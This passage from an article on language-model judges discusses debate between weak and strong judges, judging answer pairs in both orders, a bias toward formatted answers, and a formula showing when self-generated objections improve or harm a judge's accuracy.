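
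Yang and colleagues report much larger changes from debate, and in the other direction. When a weak judge debated a strong one, the final decision was up to 32 points more accurate than in the first round. But the weak judge may have adopted the strong one's verdicts, since a small Qwen judge paired with GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% and GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. Pairs of similar judges gained at most five points. Yang and colleagues do not credit the gains to the debate itself, because their program recorded any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and they kept no log of how often this happened.

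### Judging both orders

People who consider the opposite have to imagine it, but a tester can show a language model judge two answers in both orders. Soumik's judges compared each pair in both orders, and the program recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted. This raised agreement with human labels by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench but lowered it for all five judges on LLMBar, by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

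The drop on LLMBar mostly reflects the scoring. Every pair there has a better answer, so a tie always counts as an error. When a verdict depends on the order of the answers, judging in one order is right about half the time by luck, but judging in both orders produces a tie. GPT-4o's loss of 11 points would therefore mean that about 22% of its verdicts depended on the order. Giving each answer half a point when the verdicts conflict would avoid the loss.

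Judging both orders does not correct other biases, such as a preference for elaborate formatting. Soumik found that four of the five judges strongly favoured formatted text over plain prose with the same content. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this preference in Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not eliminate it.

### Objections that come too easily

People who struggle to list ten contrary reasons may conclude that few exist. The same mechanism seems unlikely to affect a language model, which can write ten objections to almost anything. But there might still be a similar effect if the later objections are weak or the model writes that it cannot think of any more, because that text becomes part of the input to its verdict. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying the number of objections the model must write.

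The ease with which models produce objections is a more likely problem. A baseball fan who struggled to explain how the Marlins might win learned something about the team from the difficulty. If a model would have written the same objection whether its verdict was right or wrong, the objection is no evidence either way, but it may still change the verdict. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, found that models' factual accuracy changed with whether a question asked for evidence supporting or challenging a claim. They did not test judges, but a judge told to attack its own verdict receives a similarly one-sided request.

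Good judges have the most to lose from this. Suppose a judge is right about a share *p* of pairs, and that writing objections overturns a share *a* of its correct verdicts and a share *b* of its wrong ones. When there are only two possible verdicts, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *a*

If the judge is right 80% of the time, objections improve its accuracy only if a wrong verdict is more than four times as likely to be overturned as a correct one. If the judge is right 95% of the time, a wrong verdict must be more than 19 times as likely to be overturned.

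Yin's citation test easily meets this standard. The critique overturned 26% of Claude's wrong verdicts and none of its correct ones, while the warning overturned 58% of the wrong ones and less than 1% of the correct ones. But the judge in that test was looking for a specific flaw that was always present in the wrong answer. For open-ended objections, a tester would need to measure *a* and *b* on pairs with known answers, including pairs where the first verdict is right but easy to attack.
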